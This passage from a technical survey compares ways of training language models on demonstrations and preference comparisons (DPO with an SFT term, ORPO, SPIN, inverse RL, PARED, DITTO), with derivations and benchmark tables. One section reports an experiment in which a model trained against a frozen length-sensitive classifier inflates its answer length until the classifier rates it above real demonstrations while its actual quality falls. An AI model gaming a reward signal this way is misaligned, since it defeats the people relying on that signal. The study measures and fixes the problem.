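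The two derivations imply different sizes for $\lambda$. If a demonstration is evidence about people's preferences, the weight should depend on the amount of data, and pooling the counts requires $w_1$ to equal the ratio of demonstrations to comparisons. If the SFT term is a safeguard against uncertainty, its weight should shrink as comparisons accumulate. In Liu and colleagues' main theorem, $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons. With that choice, the trained model's shortfall against any model that the data cover shrinks at the same rate.

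### What the SFT term changes during training

When the SFT term copies the preferred answer $y_w$, the gradient of the whole loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\big[(\delta+\eta)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $\delta=1-\sigma(\beta[g(y_w)-g(y_l)])$ is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong order. Changing $\beta$ rescales both pushes together, while $\eta$ strengthens only the upward push on the preferred answer. Raising or lowering $\beta$ is therefore no substitute for the SFT term.

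At the start of training, $\delta$ is 0.5. With the $\eta$ of 0.005 that Liu and colleagues chose, the push up on the preferred answer is only 1 per cent stronger than the push down on the rejected one. When the model gives the right order a probability of 99.5 per cent, $\delta$ is 0.005 and the push up is twice as strong as the push down. The SFT term therefore mainly affects pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

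Plain DPO can still lower the probability of the preferred answers in those pairs. The two answers to a prompt often share much of their wording, so training against the rejected answer can make the preferred one less likely too. In runs starting from two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, Liu and colleagues found that the probability of the preferred answers stayed notably higher with the SFT term than with DPO alone.

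### New demonstrations or reused answers

The formula is the same whatever $\mathcal{Q}$ contains, and papers often treat two different cases as one. If $\mathcal{Q}$ holds separate demonstrations, the demonstration term adds prompts and answers that the comparisons lack. If $\mathcal{Q}$ holds the preferred answers from the comparisons, the term adds no data, only the assumption that the preferred answer is worth copying, which is false when both answers are poor.

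Li and colleagues define Direct AIHF for demonstrations that are separate from the comparisons. Liu and colleagues' theory allows several choices of demonstrations, including the starting model's own answers, but their experiments reuse the preferred answers from the comparisons. So do the other well-known methods of this type. Most of the published evidence for a "DPO plus SFT" loss is therefore about getting more out of comparisons, and it gives little guidance on whether to buy demonstrations.

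When the SFT term reuses the preferred answers, the essential control is SFT on those answers alone. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes this control in its reasoning experiments, alongside DPO and DPO with an SFT term. When the SFT term uses separate demonstrations, the starting model matters as much, because the term adds no new data if that model has already trained on them, as Li and colleagues' 7B model had.

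### The Direct AIHF weight sweep

Li and colleagues trained the 7B model with three values of $w_1$, using about 208,000 UltraChat dialogues as demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. The table compares the resulting models' Open LLM Leaderboard scores with those of plain DPO ($w_1=0$). The last column averages the four tests of knowledge and common sense. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

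| $w_1$ | Average of all six | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 63.19 | 53.17 | 39.20 | 71.7 |
| 0.0001 | 64.28 | 60.03 | 39.80 | 71.5 |
| 0.001 | 63.80 | 58.73 | 36.84 | 71.8 |
| 0.01 | 63.46 | 57.55 | 36.61 | 71.7 |

Every weight on the demonstration term beats DPO on average, and the smallest does best. But the whole gain comes from TruthfulQA. Over the other five tests together, the best run is 0.05 points behind DPO. The two larger weights lower the school mathematics score by more than two points, perhaps because the demonstrations are general dialogues, which are poor examples of how to work through a problem.

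Li and colleagues also chose the weight for their main results, 0.0001, by its scores on the benchmarks used in the final comparison. That favours Direct AIHF over a DPO baseline with a single reported run. The lead of 1.09 points is smaller than the 1.51-point gap between two DPO models trained from the same starting checkpoint on the same source of preference comparisons, Li and colleagues' own (63.19) and the public Zephyr model (61.68).

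The best weight was the smallest one tested, so the ideal weight may be smaller still. Pooling these datasets would require a weight of about 3.4, some 34,000 times the best one. A small weight works best partly because an answer's log-probability is a sum over hundreds of tokens, so even a small weight gives each demonstration a strong influence. The starting model had also already learned from these dialogues. Liu and colleagues, who used the same starting model and the same source of comparisons, settled on a similarly small weight. Their $\eta$ of 0.005 and $\beta$ of 0.01 give a $\lambda$ of 0.00005.

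In the 1-billion-weight experiment, the SFT term made a larger difference. Self-Play AIHF, a variant by Li and colleagues, replaces the SFT term with synthetic comparisons built from the demonstrations.

| Comparisons | DPO | Self-Play AIHF | Direct AIHF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.463 | 0.640 | 0.752 | 0.710 |
| 10,000 | 0.474 | 0.674 | 0.798 | 0.896 |

Adding the SFT term to DPO, which gives Direct AIHF, raised the score by about 0.3 with both 5,000 and 10,000 comparisons, several times the variation between runs. Direct AIHF scored higher than RLHF with 5,000 comparisons and lower with 10,000, but neither result is reliable because RLHF's scores varied by about 0.09 between runs. The trend is more informative, since doubling the comparisons added only 0.046 to Direct AIHF's score and 0.011 to DPO's, far less than it added to RLHF's. The SFT term raised DPO's score but didn't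 help it learn much from extra comparisons, whereas RLHF could use them to score new answers more accurately.

### One loss or two stages

In the clearest ablation, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, 2024) reused preferred answers as demonstrations. They started from Llama 2 70B Chat, a 2023 model that already followed instructions. The model wrote 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and a program checked the final numbers. Pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones gave 55,000 to 60,000 comparisons. The researchers repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH.

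| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on preferred answers | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on preferred answers, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

The single loss beats the best other arm by 7.9 points on GSM8K, 1.3 on ARC-Challenge and 0.9 on MATH. If the separate gains from SFT and DPO added up, the scores would be 71.4, 84.8 and 16.7, and the single loss matches or slightly exceeds all three. Training in sequence falls well short of these sums on both mathematics tests and scores below the untrained model on MATH.

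Pang and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the solutions during training to see why. SFT on correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much, presumably because the two kinds share most of their text. On GSM8K, DPO alone lowered the probability of correct solutions, and lowered it faster when it started from the SFT model, so it undid part of what SFT had done. Combining both terms in one loss made correct solutions more probable and incorrect ones less so. Running SFT before training with the combined loss did not help, since the model also scored 73.1 per cent on GSM8K.

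These gains come from using the same pairs better, and the model wrote almost all of those pairs itself. The nearest thing here to separate demonstrations is GSM8K's human-written solutions. SFT on them reached 63.5 per cent, slightly less than SFT on the model's own correct solutions. Pang and colleagues also warn that their pairs were already fairly probable under the model, and that the SFT term may not be necessary when the answers come from other models.

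Liu and colleagues used public datasets whose answers came from other models, and their results fit that caution. With GPT-4 as judge on 150 held-out prompts, the model with the SFT term beat the DPO model 56 per cent of the time for Mistral and 54 per cent for Gemma. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about eight points. On MT-Bench, the SFT term raised Mistral from 7.28 to 7.38 and Gemma from 7.69 to 7.92. A stronger version of the term, averaged over the answer's tokens, raised Gemma from 45.3 to 49.9 per cent on GSM8K but left ARC-Challenge unchanged. Most of the differences favour the SFT term, but they are small.

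Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, went further and dropped both the SFT stage and the reference model. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\lambda_{\mathrm{o}}\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \mathrm{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)},$$

where $P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and the SFT loss applies to the preferred answers. The weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{o}}$ now sits on the preference term. Without a reference model, each batch needs half as many passes through a network as DPO does.

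Hong and colleagues used small OPT models from 2022 to compare ORPO with SFT on the preferred answers alone and with SFT followed by DPO. On the HH dataset, a reward model scored ORPO's answers higher than those of SFT alone 78 to 84 per cent of the time. Against SFT followed by DPO, ORPO won 41.7 per cent of the time with 125 million weights, 49.4 per cent with 350 million and 70.9 per cent with 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, its win rates against SFT followed by DPO were 48.8, 50.5 and 57.8 per cent. ORPO, which trains in one stage, was no better than the two-stage method for the smallest models but better for the largest.

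The judge was trained on the same comparisons, which may favour any method that fits them closely. The baselines are also questionable for the larger models. With Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion weights, ORPO won 71.8 per cent of AlpacaEval prompts, while SFT followed by DPO won 50.6, barely more than SFT alone. With Llama 2 7B, SFT followed by DPO produced answers that could not be evaluated. Part of ORPO's lead is therefore due to the poor results of those DPO runs.

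ORPO also avoids the cold start without a separate SFT stage, because its SFT term trains the model on the shared opening that cancels out of the DPO loss.

### When the SFT term helps and when it holds the model back

The methods differ greatly in how strongly they train the model to imitate the preferred answer. One way to compare them is to divide the SFT term's push on that answer by the preference term's push at the start of training, when the model favors neither answer. The ratios for ORPO are based on an assumed average token probability of 0.25, and the ratio for Pang and colleagues is based on an assumed solution length of 200 tokens.

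| Method | Starting model | SFT push relative to preference push |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pretrained | About 6 to 15 times |
| Pang and colleagues | Chat model, new kind of task | About 0.1 times |
| Liu and colleagues | SFT model, general chat | 0.01 times |

Developers gave the SFT term less weight when the starting model had already learned more. Three teams with different tuning procedures are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A pretrained model still needs to learn what an answer looks like, which the SFT term teaches directly. A model that already answers well needs only enough of the term to keep good answers from losing probability.

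Too much copying costs quality because the SFT term's push never fades, while the preference term's push shrinks as the model learns the right order. Suppose that a prompt has two answers, that raters always prefer A, and that only 70 per cent of demonstrations give A. With $\beta=1$ and a reference that treats the answers equally, the loss is lowest when the model gives A with probability

$$p=\frac{1+0.7\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

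The model gives A 97 per cent of the time at $\lambda=0.1$, 85 per cent at $\lambda=1$ and 73 per cent at $\lambda=10$. If the raters are right, a large weight keeps the model close to weaker demonstrators, as happened to the Atari agents in Enduro. But a large weight also keeps the model from overfitting to the ten or so comparisons behind "always" if they came out that way by chance.

A developer should therefore give the SFT term more weight when comparisons are few or noisy, when the model starts from pretraining, or when plain DPO is lowering the probability of good answers. The weight should be small when the preferred answers are just the better of two poor ones. UltraFeedback's preferred answers may be an example, since extra SFT on them lowered Zephyr's MT-Bench score. In either case, the sweep over weights should include zero, extend below the best value found, and use prompts that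 are not in the final test.

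## Learning a reward from demonstrations alone

Most ablations use plain SFT as their demonstration-only arm, but other methods that train on the same demonstrations, without any rater's comparisons, often score higher. If a combined method beats SFT but not these methods, its gain may come only from making better use of the demonstrations, and the developer could have saved the cost of the comparisons.

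These methods infer a reward by ranking each demonstration above the model's own answer to the same prompt.

### What SFT leaves unused

SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated answers and never trains against any other answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), whose team overlaps with the one behind AIHF, showed one consequence in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. They used only the preferred answers from Anthropic's HH comparisons as demonstrations. On held-out pairs, the SFT model gave the rejected answers a higher probability than the preferred ones, while two IRL methods trained on the same data favoured the preferred answers. Length may explain part of SFT's failure, since an answer's probability shrinks with every extra token, but all three methods were tested on the same pairs.

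More SFT does not seem to solve the problem. Li and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, warn that further SFT on a fully tuned 7B model only makes it worse. A method from *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) outperformed SFT with a quarter of the demonstrations.

The mathematics makes this advantage harder to explain than it looks. As in the derivation of Direct AIHF, IRL and SFT have the same ideal solution if the reward can take any value. They differ only when something limits the reward or the training. In an example from Li and colleagues, the reference model gives three answers equal probability and the only demonstration is the third answer. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. If the reward must lie between 0 and $R$, IRL gives it

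$$\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2+e^{R/\beta}}.$$

With $R/\beta=2$, the demonstrated answer has a probability of 79 per cent, and the other two have about 11 per cent each. Limiting the reward to $R$ preserves some of what the model learned in pretraining, which is useful when demonstrations are few. As $R$ grows, the difference from SFT disappears.

How much a model gains from training on worse answers as well as better ones also depends on the task. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained the imitation models on only the better sample from each pair, then ranked new samples by the average log-probability per token. For the preference models, they used both samples in each pair and the Bradley–Terry loss.

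On three tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as choosing the better of two summaries, the preference models were much more accurate than the imitation models, and their lead tended to grow with model size. On six tasks with only a right and a wrong answer, such as judging whether a Python function passes its tests, the two methods performed about equally. Askell and colleagues explain that an imitation model learning from ranked data must either use only the very best samples, which leaves little data, or copy many mediocre ones. When there are only two possible labels, as in the later Quora experiment with GPT-2, the right one already determines the wrong one.

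The experiment measured how well models rank answers, so it doesn't show which method produces better answers. The imitation baseline was also unusually strong on code, because the models had already seen a lot of Python. Askell and colleagues noted that a developer without ranked data could create some by comparing expert examples with a model's own samples. SPIN and IRL use this idea.

### How SPIN and IRL work

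*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning. It usually starts from an SFT model and repeats four steps:

1. Have the current model answer the prompts in the demonstration set.
2. Pair each demonstration with the model's answer and label the demonstration as better.
3. Train the model on these pairs with the DPO loss, using a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round as the reference.
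4. Go back to step 1 with the newly trained model.

If $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$, $y$ a demonstration and $y'$ the model's own answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each round begins almost exactly like SFT. At the first step, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_t$, so every pair has the same weight. The gradient terms that make the model's own answers less likely average to zero, because the model's probabilities must sum to one. This leaves the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. Later in the round, the methods diverge because the loss puts more weight on pairs where the model still fails to favour the demonstration.

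IRL builds the same pairs but splits step 3 in two. It first fits a separate reward model to the pairs, then trains the language model on new answers scored by that reward model. SPIN therefore differs from IRL in the same way that DPO differs from RLHF.

The main drawback of IRL is the extra compute. Li and colleagues estimate that learning an explicit reward takes about twice as long as SFT, plus the time to generate answers. A method like SPIN takes about as long as SFT, plus the generation time.

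SPIN's original experiments support using it as a control. One round of SPIN on demonstrations performed about as well on the Open LLM Leaderboard as DPO with 62,000 new comparisons, and a second round beat DPO on most of the leaderboard's tests. If training on both demonstrations and preferences beat SFT but only matched one round of SPIN, there would be no reason to collect those comparisons.

### Why the second round of SPIN collapsed

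In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng and colleagues ran two rounds of each method, starting from the same Mistral 7B SFT model and using UltraChat dialogues as demonstrations. The October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues reprints the MT-Bench scores, which are out of 10. SPIN has no separate reward model, so its RewardBench score is based on the gain $g$ of the trained model over its reference.

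| Model | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | 5.37 | 55.9% |
| SPIN, one round | 6.16 | 43.8% |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.29 | 38.9% |
| IRL, one round | 6.33 | 68.5% |
| IRL, two rounds | 6.60 | 69.8% |

One round of SPIN gave most of the improvement that IRL did on MT-Bench, but after two rounds the model was far worse than at the start. IRL improved in both rounds. These are single runs on an 80-question test, so the difference between 6.16 and 6.33 means little, but SPIN's fall to 3.29 is too large to be grading noise.

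Despite the collapse, the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard barely changed, from 60.03 for the starting model to 59.84 after two rounds of SPIN. Five of the leaderboard's six tests only compare the probabilities of fixed options, so a model can do well on them after losing the ability to write a good answer. The sixth, GSM8K, requires a written solution, and accuracy on it fell from 39.9 to 24.8 per cent.

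Zeng and colleagues attribute IRL's advantage to its separate reward model. SPIN trains the language model on a fixed set of pairs, and the model's new answers can drift away from them. IRL trains on new answers throughout, scored by a reward model that may generalise to them. The tutorial presents this explanation as an expectation, and neither paper tests it by changing only that part of the method.

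Other researchers blame SPIN's objective. *SPACE* (2025) argues that it is inherently unstable from round to round and proposes training on the demonstrations and the model's answers separately. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* points out that the difference between the model's answers and the demonstrations shrinks over the rounds, which weakens the training signal. To compensate, it keeps using the model's advantage over its earlier answers. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) found that adding a KL penalty and drawing the rejected answers from a mixture of earlier models each helped on at least some tasks.

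The rounds could become unstable when $\beta$ is small. If a round trained to completion, the model's log-odds between two answers would move by $1/\beta$ times their distance from the demonstrators' log-odds. With $\beta=1$, the model would match the demonstrators' proportions, and with a smaller $\beta$ it would overshoot them.

Suppose that 70 per cent of demonstrations give answer A and the rest give B, the model starts by giving each answer half the time, and $\beta=0.25$. One round raises A to 97 per cent. B is now far more common in the demonstrations than in the model's answers, so the next round cuts A to 0.1 per cent. Real rounds stop long before reaching these values, which softens the effect. An IRL reward model fitted completely to each round's answers could overshoot too, so a separate reward model does not guarantee stability.

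The collapse does not always happen. Li and colleagues also ran two rounds of SPIN on a 7B SFT model, using 50,000 UltraChat dialogues. The model's leaderboard average rose from 59.48 to 60.32 and then 61.02, and its GSM8K accuracy rose in both rounds. Their own method refreshed the model's answers ten times over the same number of passes through the data and reached 61.03, so the extra refreshing added almost nothing. Sixteen refreshes gave an average of only 60.25. On a 1.4B model, the average was 37.27 after SFT and 37.69 with the best of their settings. These gains are small, and the leaderboard is a poor test of written answers.

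A developer who uses SPIN as a control should therefore save the model after every round and score its written answers.

### What a reward learned from demonstrations knows

On summarization, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 demonstrations written by a 6.9-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o preferred the SFT model's summaries to the larger model's 24 per cent of the time, and IRL raised this to 33 per cent. The learned reward also became better at predicting human choices between summaries, although it had not been trained on any. But the larger model had been through RLHF on human comparisons of summaries, so its demonstrations reflected raters' preferences even though the smaller model's training used no comparisons.

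The 7B rewards are a useful check on AIHF, whose RewardBench comparison included no reward trained on demonstrations alone. IRL provides one, trained from the same starting model on the same collection of dialogues.

| RewardBench category | Demonstrations only (IRL) | Comparisons only | Both (AIHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.6 | 95.1 | 94.4 |
| Chat Hard | 62.7 | 56.6 | 55.4 |
| Safety | 48.9 | 63.7 | 64.0 |
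| Reasoning | 87.9 | 69.2 | 76.8 |
| Average | 69.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 |

The reward trained on demonstrations alone scores within 1.4 points overall of the one trained on comparisons. It is much better at telling correct solutions from faulty ones, but no better than guessing on safety. AIHF probably beats the comparison-only reward on reasoning because of its demonstrations, since the demonstration-only reward scores even higher there. Adding comparisons to the demonstrations lowers the reasoning score by 11 points and raises the safety score by 15.

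These rewards come from separate experiments, and IRL refitted its reward over two rounds while AIHF trained its reward once on the pooled data. The differences between categories are still large enough to take seriously. A developer who needs a model to refuse harmful requests can't count on general dialogues to produce a reward that favors refusals.

### Demonstrations against comparisons, head to head

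In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) compared a reward learned from demonstrations with one learned from human comparisons. They used GPT-4 to write answers to HH prompts, about 25,600 for harmlessness and 42,700 for helpfulness. They trained GPT-2 on the harmlessness data and Gemma 2B on the helpfulness data.

They did not use the demonstrations directly as the good examples for the reward model. A classifier that separates GPT-4's answers from a small model's can succeed by spotting GPT-4's phrasing and formatting. Training the small model to raise that classifier's score would teach it to copy the style whether or not its answers improved. Askell and colleagues had a similar concern in 2021 and built their code test only from model-written samples, so that models couldn't succeed by telling human code from machine code.

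Sun and van der Schaar therefore ran SFT on the demonstrations first, then trained the reward to distinguish the SFT model's answers from the original model's. Both sets of answers come from nearly the same network, so a difference between them is more likely to reflect what the model learned from the demonstrations. This reward did better than two alternatives that used GPT-4's answers directly.

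The rewards were compared using best-of-N selection. The SFT model wrote several answers to each prompt, and each reward was used to select one. GPT-4 then judged the selected answers.

| Comparison | Harmlessness: win / tie / lose | Helpfulness: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration reward against SFT alone | 68 / 15 / 18 | 93 / 4 / 3 |
| Comparison reward against SFT alone | 49 / 26 / 25 | 94 / 4 / 2 |
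| Demonstration reward against comparison reward | 42 / 35 / 23 | 32 / 30 / 38 |

Ignoring ties, the demonstration reward was clearly better than the comparison reward on harmlessness, winning 65 per cent of contests, and slightly worse on helpfulness, winning 45 per cent.

The SFT model wrote every candidate answer, so the comparison-reward arm had already learned from the demonstrations. That arm therefore combines demonstrations and comparisons, and it beat the demonstration-only arm on only one of the two tasks. If SFT had been the only control, the combination would have looked like a large success on both.

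The two kinds of data came from sources of different quality, which limits what we can conclude from comparing them. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, while the HH comparisons are between answers from weaker models. GPT-4 was also the judge, and it may favour answers that resemble its own. A reward trained on demonstrations from ordinary annotators might do considerably worse.

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) reaches nearly the same reward without training a classifier. It scores an answer by the logarithm of its probability under the SFT model divided by its probability under the pretrained model. In theory, a perfect classifier between the two models' answers would produce exactly this score. With a KL penalty towards the SFT model, the ideal result of training on it is

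$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the pretrained model. Training continues in the direction that SFT started. If SFT moved an answer from 50 to 80 per cent and $\beta=1$, this step moves it to 94 per cent, beyond the demonstrators' own rate. That helps if SFT moved the model towards better answers, but any bad habit that SFT taught grows in the same way.

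### PARED: a reward from eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, from July 2026, addresses the style problem by basing the reward on only eight numbers per answer. Its method, PARED, uses a 27-billion-weight Gemma model to score the answer for helpfulness and harmlessness. Five more numbers describe the mix of topics, and one gives the length. A logistic classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the model's answers using these features, their squares and their products. The reward is the log of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. PARED then trains the language model on new answers with GRPO and a KL penalty, and keeps refitting the classifier to recent answers.

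The GPT-5.1 demonstrations were written for two audiences, adults and children, and each audience had its own classifier. The Qwen results given earlier are win rates against the instruction-tuned starting model, and the table adds 95 per cent intervals, a smaller set of demonstrations and PARED. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs where its two verdicts disagreed.

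| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% (75.7–81.9) | 57.9% (54.0–61.7) |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% (68.4–75.5) | 64.6% (60.6–68.3) |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% (78.9–84.7) | – |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% (83.0–88.2) | 65.5% (61.6–69.1) |

The DPO arm ranks the demonstrations above saved answers from the model, so it is close to a single round of SPIN. With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED after SFT beat SFT alone by more than the uncertainty in their scores. Its lead over DPO is less certain because their intervals overlap. With 500 demonstrations, PARED scored about seven points higher than SFT, and doing SFT first made almost no difference to PARED's result.

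A combined method tested on this task would therefore have to beat 85.8 per cent, well above SFT's 79.0 per cent. Methods that need thousands of examples are also at a disadvantage with 500 demonstrations, where PARED already improves results without SFT, and DITTO works with only a handful of demonstrations.

PARED is only loosely a demonstration-only method, because two of its eight features are another model's judgements of quality. But those judgements don't account for the whole gain on Qwen. When the reward was just the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, training after SFT lowered the win rate from 79.0 to 73.8 per cent.

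The results varied with the model and the data. Gemma 3 4B gained nothing from SFT on the same demonstrations (50.1 per cent, 45.8–54.3) or from PARED without SFT (51.7, 46.5–56.8). SFT followed by PARED reached 61.8 per cent (57.7–65.7), with the gain concentrated in answers for children. For Gemma, the plain average of the two quality scores did much better than PARED, reaching 75.9 per cent after SFT, which reverses the Qwen result.

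The other test used Qwen on UltraFeedback prompts, with 4,000 demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2 and a single audience. SFT reached 56.1 per cent (50.8–61.3), PARED after SFT 66.6 (61.4–71.3) and PARED without SFT 71.7 (66.2–76.7). PARED beat SFT alone with or without an initial SFT stage, but that stage no longer helped.

It is also unclear whether PARED works by making answers more like the demonstrations. Without SFT, the distance between Qwen's answers and the demonstrations on the eight features fell by 69 per cent on HH and 78 per cent on UltraFeedback. The distance grew in the reported runs that started from SFT, which include the 85.8 per cent result.

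Separating demonstrations from a model's answers is also easier than choosing among the model's answers. On held-out data, the classifier scored a demonstration above a model's answer 83 per cent of the time for adults and 91 per cent for children. When the classifier picked the best of 16 answers from a 20-billion-parameter model, its pick beat a random choice only 58.2 per cent of the time (54.4–61.9). The 16 answers were often alike, which probably left it little to choose between.

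### How the reward rewarded length

The classifier has only eight features, so it is easy to see what it rewards. After SFT on Qwen, the weights on length were strongly positive for both audiences, so the classifier tended to rate longer answers as more like demonstrations.

To see whether the model would exploit this, Wiliński and colleagues froze the classifier and trained the SFT model against it. Average answer length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. By the end, the classifier scored the model's answers above real demonstrations in about 92 per cent of comparisons, even though the answers had drifted away from the demonstrations. The trained model's win rate was 58.1 per cent (54.3–61.8), down from 79.0 per cent for the SFT model it started from.

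Refitting the classifier during training fixed the problem. Once the model's answers became too long, length was no longer a sign that an answer was a demonstration, so the reward for length fell. Answers stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8 per cent.

Removing length from the features worked about as well:

| Start | Features | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
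| Instruction-tuned model | All eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Instruction-tuned model | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| SFT model | All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| SFT model | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Without the length feature, all four runs had win rates between 83 and 85 per cent, whether or not the classifier was refitted and whether or not SFT came first. Removing the feature raised the win rate of PARED without SFT by 12.5 points, a larger difference than the starting model or refitting schedule made once length was gone. PARED without SFT then scored higher than SFT alone, reversing their order in the headline results.

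The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. Each arm was trained once and evaluated by one judge, which may prefer certain lengths or styles. The demonstrations came from a strong model instead of people.

Length also causes trouble when the answer can be checked. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a program's check for correctness with a classifier trained on human demonstrations, so that the model answers correctly and still writes like a person. In its experiments on stories, a classifier that read the raw text relied on length and made training unstable, while one that used summarised features was more stable. A developer who learns a reward from demonstrations should track answer length throughout training and compare it with the length of the demonstrations.

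## A few demonstrations against hundreds of comparisons

Someone who wants a model to write emails in their style may be willing to write four or five examples, far fewer than most methods need. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) for this case. Like SPIN, DITTO needs no rater because it ranks the demonstrations above the model's own answers. It also has safeguards against overfitting to fewer than ten examples.

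### How DITTO works

DITTO starts from a model that already follows instructions:

1. Run SFT on the demonstrations, stopping before the model memorises them. The result is the first version of the model and also the fixed reference model for DPO.
2. Have the current version write ten answers to each demonstration's prompt, and store them with the answers from earlier versions.
3. Build comparisons from the stored answers and take ten DPO steps.
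4. Go back to step 2 with the new version, for four rounds in all.

Step 3 assumes a complete ranking, with the demonstrations at the top, followed by the model's answers from its newest version to its oldest.

In each batch, 70 per cent of the pairs rank a demonstration above an answer from the current version of the model, 20 per cent rank a demonstration above an answer from an older version, and 10 per cent rank a later version's answer above an earlier version's. Over the four rounds, the model generates 280 answers from seven demonstrations. The 40 DPO steps use about 24 pairs each, or roughly 960 comparisons in total, and require no further work from the writer.

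Training includes comparisons between answers from different versions of the model because there are few demonstrations. If a demonstration won every comparison, training would make everything else the model writes less likely. Ranking later answers above earlier ones lowers the probability of the oldest answers most. This assumes that each version is better than the last, which isn't guaranteed. In one test, the model's win rate fell by 3.4 per cent between the first and second rounds, so some of these comparisons probably favoured the worse answer.

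### Results with seven demonstrations

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 writers. Ten were students who had written emails and blog posts, and ten wrote news articles. For each writer, they trained a copy of Mistral 7B Instruct on seven of that writer's texts. They then gave GPT-4 another text by the same writer and two generated texts, and had it choose the generated text that was more like the real one.

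| Method | Students | News writers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 27.33% | 18.06% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.89% | 19.35% |
| Mistral, examples in the prompt | 46.89% | 40.37% |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.89% | 53.70% |
| SPIN | 51.56% | 62.13% |
| SFT | 56.78% | 73.89% |
| DITTO | 71.67% | 82.50% |

Each figure is a method's average win rate against the other six, so DITTO's 71.67 per cent is not its win rate against SFT alone. DITTO was also more consistent than SFT across the ten students, with win rates ranging from 58 to 82 per cent, compared with 18 to 86 for SFT. GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt came closest to DITTO on the students' texts, and DITTO's lead over it was not statistically significant.

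GPT-4 is a reasonable but imperfect judge of style, picking a student's real text over another student's 82 per cent of the time. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found that a language-model judge can be misleading about style. It tested four prompting methods on 50 bloggers, including a control with no information about the writer. The judge detected more of a blogger's typical traits in text written from a summary of their style than in the blogger's own posts. A separate model trained to recognise authorship scored the four methods almost the same, and rated all the generated text as less like the target blogger than two random bloggers are like each other. Sawant did not test fine-tuning, so DITTO might do better.

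The user study is stronger evidence because the people who wrote the demonstrations also judged the results. Each of 16 participants, many of them PhD students, wrote two emails for each of two tasks. They then made 20 blind comparisons each, 320 in all, between emails that five methods had written for two new tasks. DITTO won 68.8 per cent of its comparisons, SFT 55.5, GPT-4 with examples 51.6, GPT-4 with the participants' own prompts 46.9, and GPT-4 without examples 27.3. Each method was in 128 comparisons, so DITTO won 88 and SFT won 71. Only 32 comparisons were directly between DITTO and SFT.

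### Which parts of DITTO matter

Shaikh and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time on the students' texts.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No pairs between model versions | 68.1% |
| No pairs with older answers | 63.6% |
| All model answers written at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

Updating the reference model hurt performance the most. With a fixed reference, DPO's penalty always measures distance from the first SFT model. Updating the reference resets the penalty to zero each round, and seven demonstrations are too few to keep the model from overfitting. SPIN also updates its reference, and its score also collapsed after two rounds in the Mistral 7B experiment with thousands of demonstrations.

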